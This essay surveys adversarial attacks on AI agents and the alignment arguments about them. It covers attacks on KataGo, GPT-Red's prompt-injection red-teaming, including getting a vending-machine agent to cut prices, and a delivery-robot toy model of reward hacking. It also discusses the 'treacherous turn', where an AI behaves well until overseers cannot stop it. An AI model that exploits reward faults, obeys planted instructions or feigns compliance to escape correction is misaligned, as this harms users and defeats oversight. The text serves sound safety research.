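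In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant. The blinded runner lost to the ordinary blocker in 78% of games but beat the adversarial blocker in 99%, so the adversarial blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

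Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner by using opponents that moved at random or lay limp, which the victims had not met in training either. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the blocking and sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone did little harm there compared with situations selected for the victim's failures. But they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout, so unfamiliarity explains more of the damage in that game.

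The attack also had limits. In sumo between humanoid robots, the attacker loses if it falls, and it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its observations. A humanoid's joints supply 24 numbers to those observations, compared with 15 for a four-legged robot. The two bodies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this idea.

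### KataGo, a superhuman victim

These simulated robots were poor athletes by human standards, and a more skilled victim might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play). It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

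They made two main changes to the training method. An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to a strong victim and learn slowly, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They also let the attacker use a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. It beat KataGo without search 99.9% of the time, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. A Go player could dismiss these wins as a technicality because they relied on a scoring rule for computer Go, but KataGo's developer had trained and configured it to use that rule. When Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against early passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

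They repeated the training against this patched version and got a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a typical game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

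More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

This attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues were looking for this circular pattern, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the attacker. A win by a stronger Go program would not have shown that KataGo had a specific weakness. KataGo was bound to have some weakness, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but it is surprising that such a weak opponent could exploit it so reliably.

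Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low rates are higher than expected, because the attacker was still predicting the moves of the program it had trained against, and a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong.

People transferred the attack far more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way. Several programs therefore misjudge ring-shaped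 groups in general, not just after one exact sequence of moves.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. KataGo had an excellent test record after years of ordinary use, but that use had not exposed a failure that an amateur can avoid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their attack took a lot of computing, about 14% of the amount that went into KataGo.

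### Taking away the victim's options

An attacker who controls the environment can also remove actions. Agents can lose actions without an attacker too, such as when a hardware fault disables a motor or a software company withdraws a function the agent relies on. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied what happens when an adversary chooses which actions to remove.

Kujur used versions of Leduc poker, a small card game with two betting rounds, and varied the number of information states (situations a player can tell apart). The adversary can remove actions in any state but must leave at least one. The victim trains for 500 hands with the remaining actions, the adversary changes which actions it removes to lower the victim's winnings, and the cycle repeats about 20 times. For comparison, Kujur also removed actions at random.

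| Victim's information states | Winnings per hand, nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur concludes that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game, but nearly all of the growth comes with the first increase in size, and mostly because random removal becomes less harmful. The damage from learned removal changes much less. After subtracting what the victim loses anyway, the ratios of learned to random damage are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4. Size alone doesn't explain the initial rise, because in a resource-collection game on a small grid, with 18,604 states, learned removal was only 1.4 times as harmful as random removal.

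The explanation for the learned adversary's advantage over random removal is more convincing. Forcing the victim's action in one state lowers its expected winnings by about ρ · δ per hand, where ρ is the chance of reaching the state and δ is the difference in value between its best action and the forced one. If the victim reaches a state in 10% of hands and the forced action is 2 chips worse, it loses 0.2 chips per hand. A learned adversary concentrates on states where ρ · δ is large, while random removal mostly affects states that seldom arise or in which another action is nearly as good.

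When Kujur hid the victim's private card from the adversary, learned removal still did more damage than random removal in the smallest game (−1.71 against −0.98). The adversary therefore doesn't need full information, but it does need control over the victim's legal moves, which few outsiders would have. The losses also partly reflect a harder game, since even a perfect player would lose money if someone kept taking away its best move. The results therefore measure both the harm good targeting can do and how badly the policies play. They come from one researcher's experiments on small games.

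### Training against the attacks

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, or finding inputs on which the policy fails and training it on them. Gleave and colleagues tried this with their runner. Further training against the adversarial blocker reduced the runner's losses to it from 87% of the time to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker unless its training included both opponents. When the researchers froze the retrained runner and trained a new attacker against it, the new attacker won at least as often as the old one had. But it had to physically trip the runner, so the retraining had apparently removed the easiest way to confuse it.

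A designer wants a policy π that keeps the loss L(π, α) small for every attacker α, which is the problem

min over π of max over α of L(π, α).

A round of adversarial training lowers the policy's loss L(π, α) for the attackers α found so far, which is easier than lowering it for every possible attacker. Success against known attackers doesn't limit the loss a new one can cause. The method still works if each round fixes a large share of the remaining failures, but only experiments can show whether it does.

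In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues ran an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using a text filter instead of a reinforcement learning agent. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. According to Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the original aim was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

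Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the filter scored as safe, another language model paraphrased these passages, and the researchers trained the filter on the results. Later the contractors got a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The training used about 19,000 adversarial passages in total.

The researchers then tested the filter on about 100,000 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed 2 of these before the adversarial training and 2 afterwards, so this random test showed no improvement. But the training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from an average of 20 minutes to 44 by hand, and from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool.

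But 26 minutes of a contractor's time is still not much, and Redwood did not reach its aim. The passages that contractors got past the final filter seemed milder, often implying an injury without describing it. When the researchers used the same tool with their own methods of attack, they found blatant failures again, so the earlier passages had seemed milder partly because the contractors were weak attackers. The filter was also small, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do much better but to face the same basic problem.

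### Three attempts to defend a Go program

Go should be an easier case. The program is already far better than people, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions that contained ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

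Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The first defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the attacker was trained to find a winning strategy, and the program was then trained to beat it, playing 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The second defence was a new architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with enough search, it plays at the level of the top humans.

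They judged each defence by training a new attacker against the finished program.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move by the program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
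| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, mostly against variants of the attack they were meant to stop. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position or the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against one variant about as easily as another. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general pattern.

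The vision transformer's failure rules out convolution as the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes. They haven't tested this directly. Training against a varied population of opponents might make the program harder to exploit, as might letting it keep learning while attackers probe it.

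Some results favour the defence. After nine rounds, the program beat the attackers from earlier rounds more than 95% of the time at moderate levels of search, so it had not forgotten how to resist old attacks as it learned to resist new ones. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on an undefended KataGo had remained strong at that level. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

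Tseng and colleagues conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers could find varied attacks more efficiently. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions resist attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI tried something similar for language models, on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its other models and then used to make them more robust. The work mainly targets prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads them obeys them instead of its user.

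Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a report. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as making the agent send private data elsewhere. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the agent, reads the agent's response and revises. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider couldn't reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. The final version then goes into the task. GPT-Red gets a reward if the agent carries out the harmful goal. The agent gets one if it resists and finishes the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing all work.

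The attacker and defender learn at the same time. In early trials with one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models, which forced it to look for the weaknesses of each. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of one of OpenAI's commercial models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run for language model safety.

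On scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in more cases than the human competitors had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, to order an expensive item and offer it at that price, and to cancel another customer's order.

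OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. All of the results are the developer's own figures:

- Against one class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded.
- None of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
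- On strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

The last of these results is the most informative about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It is also by far the weakest, although grading errors account for some of the shortfall. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and attempts to extract forbidden information.

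The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the two models differ in many other ways. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence for the method. Models trained against a learning attacker became more robust to unfamiliar attacks than models trained against a fixed one.

Even a success rate of 4% may be too high for an agent that handles money or private data. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since many will fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also choose the most promising targets. (The test did leave out the additional safeguards that OpenAI puts around its models in use, which should lower the rate.)

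The Go experiments suggest a harder test, because programs that beat every attacker from their own training lost to a new one trained against the finished version. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and the figure of under 4% comes from using the same attacker against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red can adapt during an attack by querying its target, which makes it more dangerous than a fixed list of attacks. But a new attacker trained from the start against the finished GPT-5.6 could well succeed more often. Ideally, someone outside OpenAI would train it.

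## The argument that growing capability brings failures within reach

A fault in an agent's proxy reward does no harm while the agent is unable to exploit it. A weakness in its policy does no harm while the agent stays away from the situations that expose it. Either can therefore exist for years in a system with an excellent record. Many alignment researchers expect such faults to surface as agents become more capable, with little warning from the record. Their argument has four premises:

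1. Policies and proxy rewards have failure regions.
2. Tests in typical conditions reveal little about those regions.
3. Greater capability makes failure regions easier to reach. A more capable agent selects more strongly among its options, makes longer plans and has more actions. People also use it more, and it faces stronger opponents.
4. The agent's behaviour in failure regions does not improve fast enough to compensate.

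If all four are true, safety at one level of capability is weak evidence of safety at the next.

Capability here means how much an agent can bring about, which depends on its skill, the actions available to it and the time it has. A state is reachable if these are enough to get the agent there. Small gains in capability can add many reachable states. An agent with 4 actions to choose from at each step has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-step plans, while an agent with 8 has about a billion.

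Heavier use and stronger opponents can bring failures within reach even if the agent isn't searching for anything. A robot that makes a thousand times as many trips will encounter more half-closed fire doors, whatever it is trying to do. An assistant that can move money is a more attractive target for attackers than one that only answers questions.

### A corridor with a scoring fault

Suppose the delivery robot stands in a long corridor and can move left or right one step at a time. The desk where it should deliver its parcel is five steps to the right, and a parcel scanner is fifteen steps to the left. The trip ends when the robot reaches either place. Reaching the desk earns 10 points, and the true reward is also 10. Because of a fault in the scoring program, reaching the scanner earns 100 points, but the robot then blocks a fire exit, so the true reward is −50.

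A robot that plans h steps ahead compares every sequence of h moves and picks the one with the highest proxy reward. If several sequences tie, it picks the one that reaches that reward soonest.

| Steps planned | Sequences compared | What the robot does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 to 16 | Finds nothing worth doing | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 14 | 32 to 16,384 | Goes to the desk | 10 | 10 |
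| 15 or more | 32,768 or more | Goes to the scanner | 100 | −50 |

Robots that plan 5 to 14 steps ahead all behave identically and well. An owner who improved the planner one step at a time would therefore see ten faultless versions in a row, with proxy and true reward in perfect agreement. The next version, which plans 15 steps ahead, would do 60 points worse, even though its reward and its way of choosing actions are unchanged.

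Tests with random moves would hardly ever expose the fault, because only one of the 32,768 sequences of 15 moves leads to the scanner. The 15-step planner finds that sequence every time. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the same point with much larger numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security. A program in the dialogue accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from the search, not the attacker's hostility, which is also Garrabrant's point in *Optimization Amplifies*.

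Even if the robot can plan far enough ahead to reach the scanner, it will go there only if it values the scanner more than the desk. Suppose it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. It then prefers the scanner only if 100γ¹⁵ is greater than 10γ⁵, which requires γ to be above about 0.79. With γ = 0.75, the desk is worth 2.4 points to the robot and the scanner 1.3, so it goes to the desk however far ahead it can plan. Much of the dispute about the argument concerns whether capable agents will resemble the robot that prefers the scanner.

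### Could a system have no failure region?

If the owner unplugs the scanner, no amount of planning will send the robot there. Yudkowsky similarly points out in his dialogue that an attacker's intelligence doesn't matter if a program has no way to misbehave. His example is a computer that has to check passwords. A nervous programmer might encrypt the password file and hide the key, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is enough to check a password but impractical to turn back into one. An attacker who reads the file then still doesn't have the passwords.

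This works when designers can remove a dangerous state altogether, or when they can list a few permitted plans, check each one and forbid everything else. But people mostly want capable agents to find plans that nobody has thought of, and nobody can check all of those in advance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its authors knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red are better than those of most earlier defences, but they still include failures. The premise that policies and proxy rewards have failure regions therefore holds for agents that act in open-ended settings, though not for every narrow system.

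### What tests on weaker agents show

The philosopher John Danaher described what he considered a forceful reply to predictions of AI catastrophe, the "safety test objection". Developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it, and rigorous tests should establish that it is safe.

Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page from a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and other subjects, uses the analogy of drawing from barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical predictions about further draws from it, but not about draws from a second barrel unless there is reason to think the two are alike. A weak agent and a strong one, or an agent in a test room and the same agent outside, are like different barrels. Some of what is observed in one case may well carry over to the other, but statistics alone can't establish how much.

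How much carries over in the corridor depends on what the owner treats as alike. If the owner treats each one-step upgrade as a random draw from the same population, and starts by considering every possible fault rate equally likely, then Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next version exposes a fault after ten clean ones. But the owner could instead treat each plan as a draw. There are 32,766 plans of up to 14 moves, and planning 15 steps ahead adds another 32,768. Even if none of the earlier plans was faulty, the same reasoning gives a chance of about one half that the new batch contains a fault. That estimate is too high for a corridor, where most plans go back and forth between the same few places, but more realistic for a building where every extra step brings new rooms within reach.

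The record is much more informative about weaker agents. If a robot that plans 20 steps ahead still goes to the desk, no plan of up to 20 steps scores higher, so any robot with a shorter planning range that still reaches the desk will go there too. An owner could therefore test a stronger planner in a simulator and use a weaker one in the building. The simulator would have to include the scanner, and the test would not cover mistakes that only weaker agents make.

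Arbital uses the name "context disaster" for a change from good to bad outcomes as an agent becomes more capable, and gives a semi-formal definition. Let V be the true value of the outcome, with 0 standing for the value of never running the agent. Let π₁ be the policy that best serves the agent's own objective among the few it can find early on, and π₂ the best among the many it can find later. The first form of the problem is

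E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0,

where E[V | π] is the expected true value if the agent follows policy π. In the corridor, π₁ goes to the desk and is worth 10, and π₂ goes to the scanner and is worth −50.

Arbital's example is an AI whose objective is to make people smile. A weak version can do this only by being useful. A stronger version with a robot arm discovers that it can tickle people. The programmers forbid tickling, but this blocks only one way to get smiles, and a still stronger version could get more by giving people heroin.

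The other form is the "treacherous turn". Suppose the AI understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would change its objective if it gave anyone heroin. It then achieves its own objective better by behaving as they wish until they can no longer stop it. Here the programmers expect V to be positive while the AI already expects it to be negative. More behavioural testing doesn't help, because the good behaviour is part of the AI's plan. This form requires far more of the AI than the corridor does, because the AI must care about the distant future, know that it is under observation and predict how people will respond.

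Arbital also says that if the problem is hard, no AI that developers know how to build may pass a sufficiently strict test. The page compares this to trying to write a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. No program passes, and eventually someone gets frustrated enough to lower the standard.

Danaher's objection shows that tests provide evidence, and that tests on a stronger agent provide a good deal of evidence about a weaker one. But the premise that tests reveal little still stands for inferences from a weak agent to a strong one, most clearly when an upgrade greatly widens the agent's choices.

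### Robustness to scale

The corridor robot lacks a property that Garrabrant named in his short 2018 essay *Robustness to Scale*. He writes that a proposed AI design should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when its capability changes.

A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the agent actually maximised its objective. For the corridor robot, the maximum is 100 points at the scanner, so its owner could find the fault by asking where the highest score was, without building a 15-step planner. Yudkowsky's stricter check is to imagine that the agent suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would then do harm, he regards the design as faulty, however unlikely the agent is to gain such powers.

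A design is robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the agent being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts which actions people would approve of and takes only those. It might be safe if its predictions were perfect, but errors can multiply when many predictions build on each other. If the system needs 20 predictions in a row and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 are right 82% of the time. At 90% each, this falls to 12%. Garrabrant doesn't require a weak system to do its job, only to fail without doing damage. The corridor robot does this when it plans fewer than five steps ahead and finds nothing to do.

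Robustness to relative scale means that safety doesn't depend on the parts of a system being about equally capable. Suppose the owner adds a checker that simulates the first 14 steps of every plan and rejects any that cause harm. It will catch every harmful plan of a 14-step planner. If the owner then upgrades the planner to 15 steps but not the checker, the system becomes less safe, because the plan that ends at the scanner now passes. Its harm comes one step after the simulation stops.

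Real training methods have the same structure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes them as a main system trained or checked using a helper system, such as a reward model, and gives subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward gets "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive, because fooling the reward model raises the score the main system trains on. Imitation learning, in which the main system learns to copy human examples, gets "medium" for ability and "low" for incentive. In another proposed method, a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones. The essay rates its ability to exploit the helper as "high", because it can use information about its own weaknesses, but its incentive as "low", because misleading its copies would make its own answers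 worse.

The risk depends on how designers connect the parts as well as on how capable those parts are. Garrabrant presents robustness to scale as a standard, not as proof that anything will go wrong. He thinks it is so hard to achieve that people may have to rely on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far. In 2018 he worried that large jumps in capability could come quickly because AI was still near the beginning of its growth.

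### Do capable agents look for their evaluator's mistakes?

The corridor robot may be dangerous because it chooses plans by their score, rather than because it is capable. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this case in 2022. He criticises designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans solely to get high grades from an evaluator. Such an actor gains by finding plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. The better it gets at planning, the more of these it will find, so the evaluator has to be correct about every plan the actor can think of. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent actor.

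He illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about actually working hard and behaving well. While they are young, they act alike. As the first child becomes cleverer, he works out which irrelevant things influence his mother's judgement and starts doing those instead. The second child may know just as much about his mother's blind spots, but he has no reason to exploit them, because fooling her would not get any work done.

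Turner argues that an agent can use an evaluator without aiming to maximise its output. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He might overrate one of the five, but he isn't looking for ideas he would overrate. Turner also thinks that comparing all possible plans by their score is a poor picture of intelligence. A sensible agent can foresee that such a search would turn up plans that fool its own judgement, so it avoids searching that way.

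He also distinguishes training on a reward from wanting the reward. During training, rewards strengthen whatever habits led to them. A robot that never reached the scanner in training got its rewards only for going to desks. If someone later improves its foresight, it may well keep looking for desks, because nothing strengthened a habit of looking for scanners. On this view, an agent that planned directly on its score would exploit the fault as soon as it could see it, while a trained policy would learn to exploit the fault only if it reached the scanner during training.

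Critics replied that Turner's alternative moves the conflict without removing it. A designer who wants an AI to value diamonds has to instil that value somehow, and the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the designer's. If the AI then finds an easy way to make things that count as diamonds only by its own idea, the designer would call this a loophole, while the AI would see it as a good way to make diamonds. No part of the AI is trying to fool another part, but the gap between what the designer wants and what the AI pursues is as wide as before. One critic considered this an unavoidable problem for anyone who delegates a task.

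The critics also doubted that avoiding exhaustive search is enough, since people don't compare all possible plans either and still talk themselves into disastrous ideologies. A very capable AI might have to do as much thinking as a whole society, with as many chances to go wrong. An AI that searches less could also lose to a competitor that searches more. Turner answered that exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its own judgement against everything the search turns up. He accepted that his second child could make terrible mistakes, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, but argued that the boy doesn't go looking for them.

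The risk depends heavily on how many options an agent considers. A search through 10,000 options was likely to select the one-in-10,000 fault described earlier, but an agent that considers only three has a 0.03% chance of encountering it. Turner is therefore right that equally capable agents can pose different levels of danger. But an agent that considers few plans per decision may make millions of decisions, and if its idea of the goal is slightly wrong, its errors might all lie in the same direction. The dispute comes down to how accurately training can instil a goal, and whether an agent pursuing that goal would tend to encounter the remaining errors.

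Turner's objection narrows the premise about reach but doesn't refute it. Stronger selection and longer plans would still be dangerous, mainly in systems that select for a score. Such systems are common, since using a reward model to choose the best of many answers is selection for a score, and so is training. His objection doesn't affect the other routes to failure, since the second child would still meet more strange situations if he travelled more, and more swindlers if he became rich.

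### Useful systems and secure systems

Both critics and defenders of the argument often compare AI with computer security. In his 2019 essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace distinguishes making a system useful from making it secure. Engineers usually make a system useful by understanding its parts and putting them together carefully. But if much more powerful optimisers surround the system, they will turn it to their own purposes unless the engineers also make it secure. Most fields can leave security to specialists. Pace thinks AI is different because its researchers are trying to build powerful optimisers, so the attacker may come from inside the system.

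Pace's example is a prison whose staff let the prisoners work in the offices. If the guards watch one office block, they can reward good work there and punish plotting, and the offices will run better. But prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel in that block can dig it in an unwatched one instead. Watching more blocks makes the prisoners more useful, but the prison is not secure while any block is unwatched. Pace fears that better tools for inspecting AI systems could work the same way.

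Pace also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had argued that competent designers could add new terms to an AI's objective when it behaved badly in an unforeseen way. Pace replies that this assumes they will have time to make the correction. By the time the owner of a government computer notices an intrusion, the attacker is already inside and working against the repair.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that most fields are unlike computer security and that people manage them without thinking like security experts. He thinks training an AI is more like bringing up children, which parents don't treat as a contest with an attacker. An AI in training doesn't face adversaries to the same extent as a computer on the internet.

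This is a fair point about training, but it leaves two gaps. First, the Go programs met their most effective opponents only after training, and language models in use encounter instructions that people have planted for them in web pages. Second, as Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue, a search can expose faults without being hostile, as with the corridor robot, which nobody attacked.

### Uncertain goals and gradual progress

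In a reply to Pace in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that a system facing a powerful adversary needs security, but would rather not create the adversary. People might agree not to build dangerous systems. Powerful systems might turn out not to pursue explicit goals. AI might make people more capable too, so that no system ever gets far ahead of them. Or researchers might align a system slightly more intelligent than themselves and use it to help align the next. Shah also lists the possibility that patching problems as they appear will be enough, though he doesn't like that argument.

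If developers rely on a detector to stop a hostile system from arising, Shah wants a lot of confidence in the detector. But nothing is trying to defeat it yet, so it needs to fail very rarely without an adversary, which is hard but much less demanding than a worst-case guarantee.

He also doubts that capable agents will seek out extreme states. An AI that ruthlessly pursued a simple formula would keep violating common sense, and he expects such designs to fail long before they reach human-level intelligence. A more successful AI would probably behave as if it were uncertain about its goal. Strange and extreme states tend to be good for only a few goals, so an agent that isn't sure which goal is right will usually avoid them. It may also learn people's aversion to risk from their conventions. Some constraints, such as people's wish not to die, are easy to learn.

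The corridor example shows how uncertainty can help. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the scanner being worth 100 and probability 1 − p to it being worth −50. The scanner's expected value is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, which is higher than the desk's certain 10 only if p is above 0.4. If p is 0.3, the robot expects to lose 5 points at the scanner, so it goes to the desk.

This protection depends on how accurately the robot estimates p. Suppose the robot can reach 100 strange places like the scanner, all of them harmful, and has a 1% chance of wrongly putting p above 0.4 for each. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful place looks better than the desk. In that case, a robot that searches for the highest expected value will choose a place where its estimate of p is too high. Shah's argument therefore works best for an agent that remains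 cautious in unfamiliar places, and less well for one that searches widely and trusts its own estimates.

MIRI's view is closer to Shah's than Pace's essay suggests. In the same discussion, a defender of MIRI's approach told Shah that the approach also aims to avoid powerful adversaries altogether. The difference is that Yudkowsky expects this to be very hard and doesn't want a design to depend on its being easy. In MIRI's dialogue, for example, he discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too much overnight while nobody was watching, and someone objected that it was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that if the AI would do harm at some speed of improvement, "you've written the wrong code". He would have the system measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked what had changed.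 This would work whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond.

Shah agrees that such a design would be better if it took no extra time or effort, but he thinks it would take much more of both, and whether developers can spare them is an empirical question. He writes that if he became convinced that capability would jump suddenly, his beliefs would "change radically" and he would be much less optimistic. If progress is gradual, he hopes that AIs will fail in smaller, survivable ways first and so show researchers what to look for.

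A small addition to the corridor shows what this hope requires. Suppose a side room eight steps away contains a second faulty scanner, which pays 12 points but is truly worth −1. A robot that plans eight steps ahead goes there, and the owner loses 11 points compared with a proper delivery. If the owner then checks every scanner in the building, the later 15-step robot will be safe. If the owner repairs only the scanner in the side room, the large fault remains. And if the owner replaces a 7-step planner directly with a 15-step one, the new robot goes straight to the large fault, and the owner gets no earlier warning from the smaller one.

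Shah's reply therefore holds only if small faults appear before large ones, upgrades are small enough to expose them in that order, and owners fix the cause instead of the symptom. Under those conditions, a series of slightly stronger agents provides good evidence about the next one. Yudkowsky's position is more cautious and does not depend on these conditions, but nobody has shown how to build a highly capable system that meets his standard.

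### Whether good behaviour keeps up

The remaining premise is about a race. Suppose one trip in a million takes the robot into a failure region, where it fails every time. A more capable version goes there ten times as often but fails only one time in five, so its overall failure rate doubles to two in a million. If it failed there only one time in twenty, its failure rate would halve. Both versions reach the failure region more often, and only the size of the improvement decides which one is safer. (If more capable agents also do more damage when they fail, the improvement has to be larger still.)

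Capability should help most when the failure is a mistake. A robot that crashes into half-closed doors because it misjudges distances will crash less as its perception improves. Capability should help least when the objective is wrong, since a robot with better eyesight and steering reaches the faulty scanner more reliably. Arbital makes a similar distinction. A more intelligent system will tend to answer factual questions more accurately, but that doesn't by itself correct what the system values. It may know that its designers would object to the scanner, but this knowledge makes it safer only if its objective already gives weight to what they want. Shah's easily learned constraints are therefore not automatically a safeguard.

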